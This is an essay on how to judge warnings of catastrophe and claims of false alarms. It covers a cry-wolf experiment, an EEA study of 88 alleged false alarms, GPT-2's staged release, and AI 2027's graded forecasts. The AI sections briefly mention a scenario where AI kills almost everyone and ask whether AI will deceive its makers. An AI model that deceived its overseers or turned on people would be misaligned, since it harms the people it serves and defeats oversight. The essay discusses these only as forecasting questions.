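*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, describes an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that sometimes proved wrong. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but a small reduction in the rate made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of frost helped more, leading them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

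That result suggests campaigners can protect their credibility by giving honest probabilities. But coastal residents learn how much to trust hurricane warnings by seeing what follows them, and nobody has comparable experience with warnings of extinction. Also, when a campaigner says catastrophe has a 10 percent chance, the public may remember the warning but not the probability.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

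Opponents of precaution often claim that governments regulate imaginary dangers all the time. In 2001, the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies about real dangers that people ignored for too long. Its second volume, in 2013, included a chapter on false alarms to fill what the agency called an acknowledged gap.

Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms* compared 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms with the scientific evidence. They accepted only four as false alarms: the 1976 swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for example, but a US government programme found that it had damaged high-altitude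 forests. In another third, the science was still unsettled.

Lists of false alarms are therefore unreliable, and Hansen and Tickner suggest that some industries have deliberately encouraged doubt about real risks. But their definition of a false alarm also kept the number low. A case counted only if a government had regulated the activity and scientists later had at least 67 percent confidence that it did not pose the suspected risk. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism did not count because no government restricted the vaccine, even though the claim was false and frightened many British parents into leaving their children unvaccinated.

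The second test is hard to pass because scientists can seldom show that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, had by then listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. The definition also excludes rules that were far too strict for a small but real risk, and many critics of regulation complain about exactly those rules.

Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms out of 88 cases do not give a rate of false alarms, because the cases came from critics' lists and interviews, not from a random sample of regulations. They conclude that false alarms are much rarer than ignored dangers, but to establish that, they would need to draw both from the same pool of warnings. Under their rules, a warning about superintelligence could hardly ever count as a false alarm, because if governments banned superintelligence, nobody would learn whether it would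 have been safe.

### Warnings that nobody could live to confirm

If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. If people heed a correct warning and survive, sceptics can say there was no danger. Anyone who looks back at earlier predictions of extinction will therefore find that none came true, and would find the same if several had been close calls.

Survival is still some evidence, but often very little. Suppose one forecaster gave extinction a 10 percent chance in the past decade and another gave it 0.1 percent. The first expected survival with a probability of 0.9, the second with 0.999. Surviving the decade changes the odds between them by a factor of only

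0.9 / 0.999 ≈ 0.9.

Some philosophers think humanity's survival tells us less than it seems to about whether a warning of extinction was right, because we could not have observed our own extinction. On their view, survival refutes only someone who predicted that extinction was certain.

People have to judge a warning by intermediate predictions, such as when AI will reach a given ability, whether it will deceive its makers and whether safeguards will hold. A campaigner who is repeatedly right about these deserves more attention than one who isn't. But the predictions have to concern the disputed part of the argument, because someone could forecast the growth of AI correctly for ten years and still be wrong that a superintelligence would want to kill anyone.

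What the warning said also matters. No leading company followed the 2023 open letter's call for a six-month pause, and no catastrophe occurred within six months. This did little to refute the letter, because it had not predicted a catastrophe that soon.

### GPT-2, the model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text in fluent English. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the largest one, fearing that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and journalists wrote headlines about a program too dangerous to release.

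OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. In November it published the full model and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

There is reason to doubt that the staged release prevented the misuse. In August two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Anyone could use it for more than two months before OpenAI released the original, and no wave of fake news followed.

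The GPT-2 warning was probably a false alarm about that model, though it did little harm beyond making most researchers wait nine months for the full version. It has held up much better as a warning about the technology, since later models made it easy to produce spam, fake reviews and propaganda in convincing prose. People who cite GPT-2 as proof that AI companies exaggerate are often judging a different claim from people who cite it as proof that the companies were right all along.

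### AI 2027 and its grades

Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. The AI kills almost everyone in one of the story's two endings.

Kokotajlo had some standing as a forecaster. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author Scott Alexander praised a forecast Kokotajlo had written in 2021 but listed several misses. AI beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected had not occurred.

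Another co-author, Eli Lifland, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that vague predictions are more likely to be true but that detailed ones give people something specific to examine. A story with ten independent details, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, has only about a 35 percent chance of being right in full (0.9¹⁰). The timeline matched Kokotajlo's median estimate when the group began writing, but by the time they published, his median had moved to 2028, a year later than the one in the title.

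In early 2026 the group compared its predictions for 2025 with events.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, by the middle of the year | The best score was 74.5 percent |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
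| OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months | The leading American companies were at most about two months apart |
| AI agents impress in demonstrations but often fail in practice | Broadly correct |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project divided actual progress by predicted progress for each numerical prediction. On a programming test, for example, AI's score was predicted to rise 13 points from 72 percent but rose only 2.5, about a fifth of the predicted improvement. Overall, the group put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

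The group graded its own forecasts and could have chosen a more flattering method. Averaging all fifteen predictions individually would have given 75 percent, but because seven of them concerned computing power, the group averaged by category instead. It also admitted that a graph published with the scenario contained an error, and that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. It judged the story's descriptions of events more generously, and a few of those "predictions" were already true when it published them.

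The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already judged the scenario more harshly, declaring it dead after Kokotajlo moved his dates back (Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*). He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. Campaigners risk this kind of reaction when they put a year in a title, though one adviser's anger doesn't establish a cry-wolf effect.

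That verdict soon looked premature. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). On 5 November the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. They also acknowledged that their model had failed, because in August even its most aggressive version had given such an acceleration less than a 4 percent chance.

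The evidence for this reversal is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used figures from inside OpenAI and Google and found that the real research tasks AI could complete were much shorter than *AI 2027* had projected, and that the gap was growing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that the danger was closer than he would like but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent.

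Assessments of forecasters as a group have also differed over time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they had expected too much progress. In October 2026, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* reviewed eighteen months of progress and found that most groups, including Todd himself, had expected too little.

None of these grades tests the claim that makes *AI 2027* frightening, that a superintelligence would turn against people. A reader made this point in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, writing that test scores can be graded but calling a model "aligned" is "a claim, not a measurement". In their new forecast, Lifland and his colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but they also urge companies and governments to do so. If they succeed, 2027 may end without a catastrophe, and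 people will again disagree about why.

### Judging campaigners fairly

A critic can start with accuracy, but should judge each claim separately because a campaigner usually makes several. Ehrlich, for instance, predicted population growth much more accurately than famine.

For claims with probabilities, one can also measure calibration. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − outcome)²,

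where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In the earlier example of twenty warnings, someone who always says 5 percent scores 0.0475, while someone who always says the danger is zero scores 0.05. The scores are almost equal, even though heeding the first person reduces total losses from 100 to 70. With rare disasters, a complacent forecaster can look nearly as good as a careful one for a long time, so a short record proves little.

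Readers can judge a campaigner's candour long before they can tell whether the warning was right. Campaigners should disclose their doubts, their financial interests and the policies they ultimately want, and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Kokotajlo's group did well to publish figures that others could check. It did less well in choosing the title "AI 2027", because its lead author already considered that date a little early.

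Correcting errors is a good sign only if the correction is as visible as the mistake. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their corrections on their own blog, and many people who heard about *AI 2027* probably never saw them. Frequent revision can also excuse bad forecasts. A forecaster who moves the date every few months will eventually be close to the truth, so critics should score the earlier forecasts as well as the latest one.

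Campaigners also bear some responsibility for side effects they could have foreseen, whether or not the danger is real. Marcus complained that *AI 2027* practically served as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic. Campaigners can't prevent every misuse of their warnings, but they can refuse to endorse such misuse.

People who dismiss warnings should meet the same standards. Marcus wrote that human-level AI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, and gave no probability. Others can judge his prediction when that term ends on 20 January 2029.
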